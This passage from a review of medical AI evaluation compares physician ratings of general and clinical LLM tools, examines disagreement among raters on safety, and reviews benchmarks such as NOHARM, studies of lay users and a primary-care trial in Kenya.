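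The three general-purpose models had the highest average scores, with Gemini 3.1 Pro at 3.62, GPT-5.2 at 3.54 and Claude Opus 4.6 at 3.52. Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results, averaged 3.27, and the two clinical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, averaged 3.24 and 3.17. The general models had search switched on, so this result doesn't show that a model does better without sources.

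The physicians agreed poorly on individual answers (alpha 0.10–0.20), although most of their scores were within a point of each other. But all 12 ranked the general models above the clinical tools, so the difference in averages did not depend on a few unusual raters.

When physicians explained a low score, they most often complained that clinical content was missing. OpenEvidence and Google's AI Overview each received 15 such complaints, and the three general models received 17 in total. But OpenEvidence's lowest average was for clarity (2.84), which suggests that its presentation also lowered its scores. UpToDate refused 19% of the queries.

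Spichak (2026) reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that OpenEvidence demanded a retraction of the study. The company said that the researchers had wanted access to its system for a competing product and had published after it refused. The researchers stand by the study and say they disclosed their interests as the rules required.

A rival study, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), soon found the reverse. In it, 149 physicians compared pairs of answers to 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence. The physicians judged answers to questions from their own specialties and did not know which systems they were comparing. They preferred OpenEvidence to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 on all five qualities, including completeness and clinical utility, which is the closest of the five to actionability.

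OpenEvidence ran the data collection and paid the physicians, although none of the authors works for the company. It emailed 12,000 physicians to recruit those 149. Feng and colleagues suggest several reasons why their results differ from those of the *Nature Medicine* study, including that their panel was larger and that it compared answers in pairs instead of scoring them separately.

The source of the questions may matter most. Doctors probably bring different questions to a chatbot than to a reference tool, and in each study the kind of system that doctors had chosen for the questions performed best. When Feng and colleagues used questions from HealthBench instead, OpenEvidence still performed best, but its lead in accuracy fell from 25 to 14 points.

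### Citations can raise the score for completeness

Feng and colleagues also ran an approximate test of the halo effect. They randomly assigned about two-thirds of the physicians to read answers without citations and the rest to read answers with them. The table shows OpenEvidence's lead, the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost.

| Quality | Citations hidden | Citations shown |
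|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 24.7 | 35.7 |
| Clinical utility | 29.6 | 46.2 |
| Completeness | 30.9 | 51.6 |
| Source quality | 38.8 | 59.3 |
| Verifiability | 26.2 | 59.7 |

Showing citations increased OpenEvidence's lead in verifiability, as expected. It also increased the lead in completeness by about 21 points, even though a reference does not add a missing treatment to the text. The physicians may have given OpenEvidence credit for completeness because its sources looked good, or they may have recognised the product from its citation style.

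This is the most direct evidence of a halo effect in clinicians so far, though it comes from only 49 physicians who saw citations, and they did not all judge the same questions as the others. It also casts some doubt on the actionability gains in Göttingen, where every grounded answer displayed its citations. But OpenEvidence led on completeness and clinical utility even with the citations hidden, so the halo effect can't explain its whole lead.

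Length also had a large effect on completeness. GPT-5.5 lost by 41 points when its answer was shorter, which was usually the case, and won by 29 when its answer was longer. OpenEvidence won either way, by 55 points when its answer was longer and by 12 when it was shorter.

### What predicts a gain

The strength of the base model seems to matter most when the questions cover established knowledge. In the stage-wise study, retrieval helped less as models improved, and the weaker models also gained most in the oral-cancer guideline study. Some of these tests leave little room for improvement. In OpenEvidence's own evaluation, which Healthtech Analytics reports, three recent general-purpose models each answered more than 99% of MedQA questions correctly. A large benefit found with an old or small model is therefore a poor guide to how much retrieval will help a new one.

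The quality of the search matters for every model. A larger collection of sources is not always better, because it contains more to get wrong, but Kim and colleagues found that a smaller one can also fail. On the JAMA cases, searching only Wikipedia, or only textbooks and guidelines, made the Llama models less accurate than using no sources, while searching everything together helped. The oral-cancer team could use a single document because they had written their questions from it, but a hospital rarely knows in advance which document contains the answer.

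Better searching can also repeat the model's mistakes. In one child's case, Llama's first guess was parvovirus infection, so the improved pipeline searched for evidence about parvovirus and found none on the correct diagnosis, ehrlichiosis, a tick-borne infection.

This helps explain why the type of question matters. Ordinary search found a relevant passage more often for patients' questions than for exam cases, and its passages covered 54% of the must-have statements for patients' questions, against 28% for exam cases. A patient who asks about a drug usually names it, whereas an exam case describes symptoms, and the most useful search term is the diagnosis the model is supposed to work out. Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programmes at a medical education centre in Boston, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence to look up something simple like a drug dose, and a general-purpose model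 for a second opinion on a tricky case.

Retrieval also depends on relevant studies existing. Low and colleagues searched the literature in advance and classed 23 of their 50 questions as novel because no study clearly addressed them. OpenEvidence gave actionable answers to two of the novel questions and 13 of the other 27. ChatRWD, which could run its own study, gave actionable answers to 12 of the novel questions and 10 of the others.

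Retrieval is therefore most promising for questions whose answers are written down somewhere but aren't in the model's memory, such as those in a guideline published last month, a hospital's own protocol or a patient's record. Kim and colleagues point out that benchmarks like theirs rarely include such questions, so their results for GPT-5.4 may understate how much retrieval could help a strong model in a hospital.

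## Do clinicians agree on what is safe, and for whom?

Two senior neurologists in Göttingen scored the same 11 answers about Guillain-Barré syndrome and CIDP without seeing each other's marks. They ranked the answers in much the same order for verifiability, with a Spearman correlation of 0.79. The correlation was 0.60 for temporal precision and 0.34 for completeness. There was almost no relationship between their scores for non-expert safety (safety if a GP follows the answer), with a correlation of −0.09.

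Ahmed and colleagues write that this result "is not a measurement problem". They think the two neurologists disagree about what a GP can safely do without a specialist. That is plausible, since one might let a GP start steroids and the other might want the GP only to refer. But the team reports no interviews or comments in which the neurologists describe such views. It also calls for harmonised training on this dimension, so it seems to think some of the disagreement is avoidable.

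### Other explanations for the disagreement

Eleven answers are too few to show that the neurologists disagreed. By the usual approximation, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of −0.09 is about −0.65 to 0.55, so the neurologists may have agreed moderately well. The interval for verifiability is also wide, from about 0.36 to 0.94.

The scale is also ambiguous. A 1 means the answer "could lead to patient harm" and a 3 means it is "mostly safe", but both descriptions fit an answer that is correct except for one missing warning. Two neurologists could notice the same omission, agree on how serious it is, and still give different scores.

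Scores that barely vary can also produce a low correlation. One of the two neurologists gave the six baseline answers an average of 2.83 for safety with a standard deviation of 0.41, consistent with five 3s and one 2. With so many ties, changing one answer's score by a point can alter the ranking. But low variation only partly explains the low correlation, because her safety scores for all 11 answers had a standard deviation of about 0.70, calculated from the published figures, which is not far below the 0.83 for verifiability.

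Differences between the two systems accounted for about two-thirds of the variance in verifiability scores, but less than a fifth of the variance in safety scores. To agree on verifiability, the neurologists mostly needed to notice which answers had PMIDs, but they had no such visible clue for safety.

A correlation near zero means the two neurologists disagreed about which answers were dangerous. If one simply trusted GPs less, she would give lower scores throughout, but the two could still rank the answers identically. Different views of GPs could cause the disagreement if, for example, one neurologist worried mainly about wrong prescriptions and the other about late referrals.

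Physicians' judgements on HealthBench show a similar pattern. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians. Consistent differences in strictness between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variance, so the physicians did not divide neatly into strict and lenient. The choice of criterion explained 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% was specific to the case or due to chance.

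The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded. Genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Missing context explained only about 3% of the variation, and these criteria did not cover safety for a GP. Still, the Göttingen question also lacks context, so each neurologist had to assume which tests the GP could order and how soon a specialist could see the patient.

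### Whole answers or single sentences

A different way of rating might improve agreement. Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LONGQAEVAL*, using a framework they now call CQA-Eval. They took 100 patient questions from K Health, an online medical service, each answered by a physician, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. Six physicians rated the 300 answers, with three rating each one.

The physicians rated whole answers in one design and up to six highlighted sentences per answer in the other. They judged whether the text was correct and relevant to the question, and whether it communicated risks. The team used the last judgment to measure safety. That measure is narrower than the Göttingen question, because an answer can mention no risks and still be harmless.

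The table gives their agreement as Randolph's kappa, which estimates chance agreement by assuming raters pick categories at random. The sentence ratings have two figures because the team analysed them separately and also combined them into one verdict per answer.

| Quality | Whole answer | Sentence by sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 and 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 and 0.29 |
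| Safety | 0.24 | 0.43 and 0.27 |

Doctors probably agreed more on correctness because they rated single sentences. A doctor can check "ringworm is a fungal infection" without reading the rest of the answer, but scoring a whole answer means deciding how much one wrong sentence should count against several right ones. Agreement was also high partly because there were few errors, and raters who consider almost every sentence correct will rarely disagree.

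Relevance depends more on context. A sentence about contraception belongs in an answer about isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes severe birth defects, but may look irrelevant on its own. One physician told the team that highlighted sentences were tricky because they still had to be put in context.

Neither design worked well for safety. Highlighting sentences does not help a rater find a missing warning. As Bologna and colleagues point out, the rater has to work out what the answer should have contained. Sentences can also be harmless separately but dangerous together, for example if one gives an adult dose and the next recommends the drug for a child.

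The choice of design also changed how physicians' answers compared with those from Llama and GPT-4. When physicians rated whole answers, the average score for communicating risks, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.38 for Llama, 0.20 for GPT-4 and 0.03 for physicians. When they rated sentences, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.31, 0.31 and 0.29. A researcher who used only the whole-answer ratings would conclude that physicians hardly ever warn patients about risks.

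When each physician rated six answers again at the end of the study, their verdicts on risks often changed. For whole answers, they repeated their earlier verdict on correctness 97% of the time, but on risks only 47% of the time. For sentences, they repeated their verdict on risks 67% of the time. Six answers per physician is very few, and the team draws no firm conclusion. But if the neurologists in Göttingen were similarly inconsistent, some of their disagreement about GPs would be chance variation rather than a settled difference of opinion.

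### When clinicians do agree

Other panels have agreed well on safety, at least when they only had to choose between "safe" and "unsafe". In *Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots*, five raters judged 220 answers to parents' questions about vitamin D deficiency. Their Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.84.

An, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Chatbot Responses to Cancer Survivorship Questions in Hong Kong*, report a kappa of 0.94. Their panel of four doctors and a nurse had agreed in advance on which faults made an answer unsafe:

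- advising a change of treatment without a clinician's approval
- playing down severe symptoms, or failing to advise urgent care when the patient needs it
- recommending an unproven therapy in place of standard care
- giving a diagnosis without a suitable disclaimer

The same panel agreed poorly on how clinically useful the answers were, with an intraclass correlation of 0.27 on a five-point scale. Comparing this with the 0.94 for safety exaggerates the benefit of naming the faults, because the panel members scored usefulness separately but settled each safety verdict by discussion. The 0.94 compares their joint verdict with that of one blinded assessor, so it does not show how often the five would have agreed on their own.

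The choice of statistic can also make agreement look much better. In *Validation of an AI-powered mobile application for personalizing medical note explanations*, 15 experts each reviewed the same ten AI-generated explanations and rated them safe in 87.3% of their verdicts. Pairs of experts agreed 78.1% of the time, which gives 0.72 on Gwet's AC1, an agreement measure that researchers often use when most ratings fall into one category.

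However, two experts who each randomly rated 87.3% of the explanations safe would agree 77.9% of the time. Calculating chance agreement this way, as Fleiss' kappa does, gives a score of only about 0.01. The experts agreed that most explanations were safe, but they hardly agreed on which ones were unsafe. The lower score is more informative for someone trying to remove dangerous answers.

### Agreement is not proof

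Raters who agree closely can still all be wrong in the same way. The experts in the oral-cancer study agreed closely even though their blinding had failed. Three neurologists at one hospital might all assume that a GP can arrange nerve tests within days. They would then all rate an answer recommending those tests as safe, but that answer could be dangerous where patients wait months for them.

In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) found signs of shared leniency among LLM judges. Afrasyab deleted the second half of the user's last message in HealthBench conversations and had the judges decide whether each reply handled the missing information appropriately. Four judges from different companies reached a kappa of 0.65 over 200 replies, while two independent clinicians reached only 0.47 on a sample of 50.

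On that sample, the judges approved between 66% and 84% of the replies. One clinician approved 70% and the other 52%. If the stricter clinician was right, the judges agreed with each other partly because they were all too lenient. But the other clinician's 70% is within the judges' range, and the agreement statistics cannot show which clinician was right.

Raters can also reach the same verdict for different reasons. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026), which compares an LLM judge with clinicians on completeness, warns that "shared verdicts do not imply shared reasoning". Two neurologists might both rate an answer 2 for safety, one because a dose is too high and the other because the answer does not advise urgent referral. Their scores would match, but a developer who heard from only one of them would not know to fix the other problem.

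### The specialist, the GP and the patient

The same advice can be safe for one reader and dangerous for another. Suppose an answer about suspected Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can paralyse the breathing muscles, says only to "monitor breathing". A neurologist would know to measure the patient's lung capacity repeatedly. A GP should send the patient to hospital at once, but might not if the answer doesn't say how quickly the disease can progress. A patient at home might wait to feel breathless, by which time it could be too late.

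The Göttingen safety scores are specialists' estimates of how safe the answers would be for a GP. No GP took part to correct the specialists' assumptions, and the scores do not apply to patients.

Some researchers do ask about patients directly. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), 15 physicians marked a chatbot's answer as unsafe if a patient or caregiver acting on any part of it could harm the patient. They recorded missing information separately. One example in their instructions is an answer about a child's fever that does not mention that a baby under three months old with a temperature above 38°C needs emergency care. Many new parents would not know this, though a GP would.

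*K-QA* (Manes, Ronn and colleagues, 2024), an older benchmark, shows how hard such errors can be for a patient to notice. Doctors answered 201 questions from K Health's users and marked the must-have statements in their answers. The models of the time covered at most 67.7% of these statements. One model wrote that there were no known major interactions between Buspar, an anxiety drug, and the antidepressant Zoloft, but the doctors' answer warned that the combination may raise the risk of serotonin syndrome, a potentially dangerous drug reaction.

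Manes and colleagues say subtle errors like this are especially risky for lay users. A doctor who doubted the answer could look up the interaction, but a patient would have little reason to doubt a calm, definite reply. The team suggests that public medical sources lacked the information and that the model treated its absence as evidence that the combination was safe. If so, a model with retrieval could make the same mistake whenever its sources omit a warning. The 67.7% figure is out of date because current models are much stronger, but they can still make this mistake.

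### Parents and physicians read the same summaries

Physicians may also misjudge what lay readers want. In *Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Clinical Summaries Through a Dual-Perspective Framework* (2026), Han and colleagues had GPT-4o mini summarise notes on 50 children in a heart intensive care unit. Eight paediatric cardiologists and ten parents of heart patients reviewed the summaries, with two cardiologists and two parents reading each one next to the original notes. None of the parents had a medical background.

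The cardiologists gave an average rating of 2.97 out of 4 for how helpful a summary would be to a patient's family. The parents answered three questions about helpfulness, and their average ratings were 3.25, 3.26 and 3.36. The difference between the groups was statistically significant. Agreement within each group was reasonably good (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.69 for the cardiologists and 0.75 for the parents), so a panel of only cardiologists could have seemed reliable while underestimating how helpful parents found the summaries.

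The parents were not necessarily better judges of the summaries overall. They scored readability and helpfulness, while the cardiologists also scored accuracy (3.19) and completeness (3.04). The cardiologists often thought a summary needed some revision. A parent could find a summary very helpful without noticing that it omitted something important. The parents were also reading about other people's children, and might have reacted differently to bad news about their own.

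The parents rated the summaries easy to read, averaging 3.36 out of 4, although the text was at a US tenth-grade level, not the sixth- to eighth-grade level the team had requested. Nobody tested whether the parents understood them. Trust is no better a measure of understanding. In *Exploring ChatGPT effectiveness in addressing direct patient queries on colorectal cancer screening*, ten lay people rated ChatGPT's answers trustworthy in every case, while experts gave the same chatbot an average of 4.1 out of 5 for accuracy, and 3.7 in its weakest scenario.

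A clinician can recognise a wrong dose or a missing warning, but can only guess whether a patient would understand the warning, remember it and act on it in time. According to *ReLay* (2026), earlier research found that lay readers can misinterpret advice that experts consider accurate and then fail to act appropriately. Before any patient is at risk, researchers could check this by showing lay people an answer and asking what they would do next and which symptoms would make them call an ambulance. They would still need evidence from actual use to learn what patients do and whether they come to harm.

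### How to get better safety scores

Safety forms should have a place for raters to name the harm they have in mind. For Guillain-Barré syndrome, a checklist might cover whether the answer recommends urgent hospital assessment and breathing checks, and whether it suggests any treatment that could make the patient worse. Bologna and colleagues also suggest risk checklists. In the K-QA study, three physicians reached a kappa of 0.70 when they judged whether an answer included or contradicted a particular statement, which suggests doctors can agree fairly well once they are told what to look for. Raters would still need space to report dangers not on the list.

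The form should also describe the reader. "A GP who can order blood tests today but cannot get a neurologist's opinion for two weeks" leaves raters much less to guess than "a non-specialist GP". Researchers who want to know about both GPs and patients need a separate question for each, and ideally GPs should answer the first. Specialists would still be useful for spotting errors that neither a GP nor a patient would recognise.

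Severity and likelihood also need separate scores. An answer that recommends an unnecessary blood test will often cause a small inconvenience, and one that leaves out a breathing check may in rare cases cause a death. On the Göttingen scale, a rater could reasonably call both "mostly safe". Raters could instead use one scale for the severity of the worst likely outcome, from no harm to death, and another for its likelihood. Separate scores would distinguish the two answers and show whether raters disagree about severity or only about likelihood.

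Training should help raters use such scales consistently. In *Patient education for neuromyelitis optica spectrum disorder using large language models*, three experts attended a training session and received a manual with examples for each dimension before scoring 120 chatbot answers. But if a trainer's examples are too lenient, training could make all the raters lenient in the same way. Researchers should therefore have people from different hospitals write the examples, and record each rater's scores and reasons before any discussion.

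Those reasons would also help test the explanation Ahmed and colleagues prefer. If the two neurologists name the same danger but disagree about whether a GP could manage it, they have different views of GPs. If they name different dangers, they may just have noticed different things. Having each neurologist rescore some answers a few weeks later would show how much of the disagreement is due to chance.

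## Do good ratings predict safe use?

A rating covers one answer to a question that researchers wrote in advance, so a good rating doesn't guarantee safe use. Even if every neurologist in Göttingen gave an answer about Guillain-Barré syndrome full marks for safety, a GP using the same system could still harm a patient. The GP might leave out a symptom and get a different answer, misread the advice, or trust a citation without opening it. Safe use also requires the system to answer as well as it did in the test and the GP to make a sensible decision.

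If each of those five steps went right 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five would go right only 59% of the time. The steps aren't independent, since a doctor who checks the sources may catch a bad answer. But a system can still do well on one step and help fewer people than you'd expect from its scores.

### Scoring each action for harm

NOHARM (Numerous Options Harm Assessment for Risk in Medicine) is a benchmark that estimates what could happen if a doctor followed an answer exactly. According to *First, do NOHARM* (2025), it has 100 cases based on real messages from primary care doctors to specialists at Stanford. The research team changed some details so nobody could identify the patients. The team revised the benchmark in July 2026.

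LLMs suggested a wide range of good and bad actions for each case, and physicians merged duplicates, leaving 4,249 actions. Three physicians then scored each action from 1 to 9 without seeing each other's scores. A 9 means the doctor should take the action and omitting it could cause severe harm. A 1 means taking it could cause severe harm, and scores of 4 to 6 mean the benefit is uncertain. For a simple urinary infection, a urine test and a standard antibiotic would score high, and opioids for the pain would score low. The team counts an error as severe only if all three physicians rated it as severe.

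The physicians' scores fell within a three-point range for 95.5% of the appropriate and inappropriate actions. That is a fairly loose definition of agreement, but the two senior neurologists in Göttingen barely agreed on the safety of whole answers. Scoring one action at a time is probably easier than scoring a whole answer.

LLM-based software then finds the actions in a system's answer and matches them to the list. It agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other (kappa 0.80 against 0.78).

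Among the general-purpose models, GPT-5.5 had the lowest rate of potential severe harm, at 8.9% of cases, and Llama 4 Maverick had the highest, at 24.5% (Klaus and MacCarthy, *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them*, 2026). Some clinical tools did better, and AMBOSS's *Independent benchmark* (2026) gives the company's own tool, LiSA, the lowest rate of any system tested, at 2.9%. A hypothetical doctor who recommended nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases.

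Because recommending nothing can only cause errors of omission, that last figure means that about 37 of the 100 cases included an action that all three physicians thought it severely harmful to leave out. In most of the cases, then, a severe omission was not possible, which makes a rate of 8.9% look less reassuring.

More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. This is a problem for anyone relying on ratings, because a missing warning is harder to notice than a wrong one. *IatroBench* (2026), a separate benchmark with preregistered hypotheses, also found that all six models had higher average scores for harm by omission than for harm by commission, meaning harmful advice. GPT-5.2 scored 1.13 for omission and 0.09 for commission. Claude Opus had the lowest omission score, but that result deserves some caution because Claude Opus also graded the answers.

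An answer can also look careful but be dangerous. In one NOHARM case, a woman with advanced melanoma has had a severe reaction to nivolumab, a cancer drug, and wants to continue taking it. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead with the next dose, using other drugs to reduce the risk, a slower infusion and checks every 15 minutes. NOHARM presents the second answer as the weaker one. Because it is quite specific, a reader who didn't know the guidance might rate it highly for actionability.

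NOHARM's percentages are not rates of actual injury, as its team points out. The grader is strict and often counts an action as missing if the answer only implies it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might add without being told. Klaus and MacCarthy use the figures to warn the public about chatbots, but the questions came from doctors who wanted a specialist's help. The rate for patients' everyday questions could be higher or lower.

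In the *Nature Medicine* study, physicians rated general-purpose models above OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, but on the NOHARM benchmark, clinical tools that use retrieval did better than the general models. The two studies used different questions and different versions of the products, so each ranking could be right for its own setting. NOHARM did not score citations, so it can't show whether the better-cited answers were safer.

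### Asking the same question again

Raters usually see one answer to each question, but an LLM can answer the same question differently the next time. In *Evaluating the First CE‐Marked LLM‐Based Chatbot for Evidence‐Based Neurology*, Kirschner, Epping and colleagues (2026) tested this with Prof. Valmed, a chatbot that answers doctors' questions from a curated medical database. Its CE mark means it meets European rules for medical devices. In June 2025, they asked it 130 questions based on American neurology guidelines, four times each.

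Two raters marked every answer as correct, inaccurate, wrong or refused, and a third settled their disagreements. Across repetitions, the most common verdict was "correct" for 76.2% of the questions, "inaccurate" for 14.6% and "wrong" for 6.9%. The chatbot refused the remaining three questions, all on diagnosing brain death. The verdict varied between repetitions for 17 questions (13.1%), so their results would have depended partly on luck if the study had collected only one answer to each.

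Kirschner and colleagues call this variability low, which seems fair, but consistent answers can still be wrong. The usual verdict was "inaccurate" or "wrong" for 28 questions, and the verdict varied for only 17, so at least 11 got the same unsatisfactory verdict all four times. A doctor who repeated one of those questions as a check would have been falsely reassured.

Four repetitions can also miss occasional failures. A system that gives a dangerous answer one time in ten has about a 66% chance of giving no dangerous answers in four attempts. The questions were public before the test, so the chatbot may have learned some of the answers in training. This could make it look more accurate and more stable than it would be on new questions.

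Doctors also rarely describe a case in the same words. NOHARM tested ten versions of each case, made by adding details, such as an old illness, that a specialist had judged should not change the advice. It then took each system's worst score across the versions. That score cannot rise as versions are added, but it fell less for the clinical tools than for the general models. A panel reading only one version of each case would miss this advantage.

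### When members of the public ask

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested what happens when the person asking has no medical training. They recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each up to two of ten written scenarios, each describing a common condition as if the participant had it at home. Participants chose what to do, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered.

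The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they normally would, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

When the models received the full scenario directly, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time. They were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

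Users did not give the models all of the information. The team read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with an incomplete description of the symptoms, though in seven of those the user added more symptoms later. Across the full set, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66–73% of conversations.

Information was also lost between the models' replies and the participants' final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of them were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, so participants were barely better than chance at picking out the good suggestions. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two people described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar terms. One received advice to seek emergency care, and the other to lie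 down in a dark room.

Command R+, which searched the internet before answering, mentioned a relevant condition more often than the other two models did. But its users did no better at naming relevant conditions than the other models' users.

Testing the models with simulated patients would have missed much of the problem. When an LLM played the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and its results for each scenario were unrelated to those of real people. This is a reason to be cautious about benchmarks built on simulated conversations, including the original HealthBench.

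The study tested models from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing symptoms. The participants weren't ill, and somebody with real chest pain might ask more questions, or panic and ask fewer. Bean and colleagues also didn't have clinicians rate the conversations, so the study compares use with the models' accuracy, not with clinician ratings like those in Göttingen. But a doctor who rated the models' direct answers would have learned little about the conversations.

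Readers with medical training may get much more from a model. In the randomised trial *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 34 students with access to an LLM put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, against 32.4% for 34 students without. For one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, the figures were 85.3% and 0%. Medical students know which findings to report and can recognise a plausible diagnosis, which may explain why they did better than Bean's participants. However, the cases and models also differed between the two studies, and both used written cases rather than real patients.

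### Would the reader catch a mistake?

Ahmed and colleagues argue that citations make errors easier to catch. They tested the model with 15 planted false statements, which illustrate the errors a reader would have to catch. Some swapped the antibodies that cause two diseases, and others recommended the wrong treatment. The model resisted 12 of the statements. In one of the other three cases, it mixed the false statement with correct information and contradicted itself about nerve tests.

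In the other two, it repeated the false statement. One answer warned that steroids are harmful in Duchenne muscular dystrophy, where they are standard treatment. The other recommended steroids as the first treatment for Guillain-Barré syndrome and dismissed the treatment that works. Both failures concerned treatment, where a mistake is most likely to reach the patient. The failure rate was 13% (2 of 15), but this estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 38%.

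Ahmed and colleagues report that all 15 errors were detectable through citations, and they attribute the system's safety to this. But in 12 of the 15 cases the answer was right, so a reader had only three errors to find. The team describes no test in which clinicians tried to find them. A neurologist would probably spot the problem with the steroid advice without any citation. A GP who had never treated Duchenne would have to doubt the advice, open the cited paper and read enough of it to see the problem. The earlier evidence on citation support suggests that doctors often stop at judging whether a source looks reliable.

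Ahmed and colleagues add that models without structured evidence lack this resistance to errors. The experiment doesn't show that, because the plain baseline received no false evidence. The model resisted the false statements because of what it had learned in training, and the baseline had learned the same things.

In 2025, Biro and colleagues published a more realistic test, a simulation in which primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Some of the drafts contained errors. The physicians missed two thirds of the erroneous drafts on average, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Medical Economics reports that most of the physicians missed serious mistakes. The patients weren't their own, and knowing a patient's history might have alerted them to some of the errors. Replies to patients also don't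 normally include PMIDs, so the result doesn't show whether citations would have helped. Still, it gives reason to doubt that doctors will catch an error just because they could.

A direct test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could mix the three faulty answers from the neurology study with correct ones and give them to GPs, with citations shown to only half of the GPs. If the citations work as intended, that half should catch more of the errors in the time they would have at work.

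Other evidence on patients' messages shows that highly rated AI drafts can go largely unused. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. Raters often found the drafts at least as informative and clear as clinicians' own replies, and in several studies they praised the drafts' empathy. But when health systems tried the drafts in practice, clinicians seldom used them and nearly always had to edit those they did use before sending.

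Some of that editing may be a matter of taste, since the drafts were usually longer than clinicians' own replies. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) reports a more serious fault. In a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 primary care conversations, the drafts often missed clinical context. A rater who reads only one message and one reply may not know what the patient's record says, so a reply that lacks this context can seem complete.

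### From good advice to better outcomes

Correct advice helps only if the doctor uses it. In a randomised study by the NOHARM team, 101 US physicians in general fields such as family medicine each wrote management plans for six of the benchmark's cases. They used ordinary references for two cases, a GPT-5.4 chat window for two, and any resource they liked for two. The team scored the plans the same way as the models' answers.

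Access to AI improved the plans, but the physicians often left out appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had suggested, and they still scored lower than many models alone. If they had added all of its suggestions to their own plans, they would have scored higher than GPT-5.4 did, so the physicians and the model were evidently missing different things.

The physicians may have sensibly left out some routine advice, as they might when writing a plan for a colleague, but NOHARM gives answers credit for including it. LLMs, including an earlier GPT-5 model, also drafted the list of possible actions, so the scoring may favour what LLMs tend to suggest. The scores also rate only the text of an answer and don't measure how safely people use it.

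In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues measured what happened to patients. Their trial ran from April to July 2025 at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi run by Penda Health, a private company. Patients there see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. The team randomly assigned 52 officers to work with AI support and 51 to work without it.

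The tool, AI Consult, used GPT-4o to read what the clinical officer typed into the patient's record. It showed green if it found no problem, yellow for a minor concern and red for a serious one, with advice that the officer could follow or ignore. Researchers phoned the patients 3 and 14 days later, without knowing which group each had been in. A panel of family physicians then decided whether the treatment had failed, for instance because the patient had returned with the same symptoms or needed emergency care.

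Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the difference was not significant (95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher). The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics, with one clinic contributing 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group.

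Experts' ratings of the consultations showed a much clearer benefit. In a review of 2,000 records, the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes were about 70% higher with AI (p ≤ 0.001 for all three). But the officers could copy the tool's suggestions into their notes, so some of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care.

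The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8%. The officers followed it fully in only 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the officers' decisions were justified in only 28.4% of cases. Since the officers fully followed the advice in only 195 cases, most of the 716 unjustified decisions must have involved ignoring at least part of it. Even accurate ratings of the advice could therefore predict little about outcomes.

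The trial doesn't rule out a useful benefit. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. They estimated five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. A reduction of five would be about a quarter of the failures, and good value at around four US cents per patient for the model. But most patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does, which makes such an effect hard to detect.

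The researchers call the tool safe, and reviewers linked none of the 27 hospitalisations or six deaths to it. But the researchers say the trial was too small to detect rare harms, and estimate that finding modest differences in hospitalisations or deaths would take more than 100,000 patients. Penda's clinics already had regular audits and feedback, so the tool might help more where care is worse. In an earlier study of 40,000 visits in the same network, using a nearly identical tool, better notes and closer adherence to standards were associated with fewer errors in diagnosis and treatment. This is more evidence of better care processes, but it doesn't show whether patients recover more often.

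### Compared with the care people already get

Patients who don't use a system will get some other form of care, which may be worse, so these studies don't necessarily mean that nobody should use a system until it has succeeded in a trial. In *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026), Kenyan nurses wrote short cases from their own work, and doctors and five LLMs answered them as if advising a nurse. Six experienced family physicians scored the answers to 507 cases without being told the source of each answer. The table gives the average scores, where 5 is always the best.

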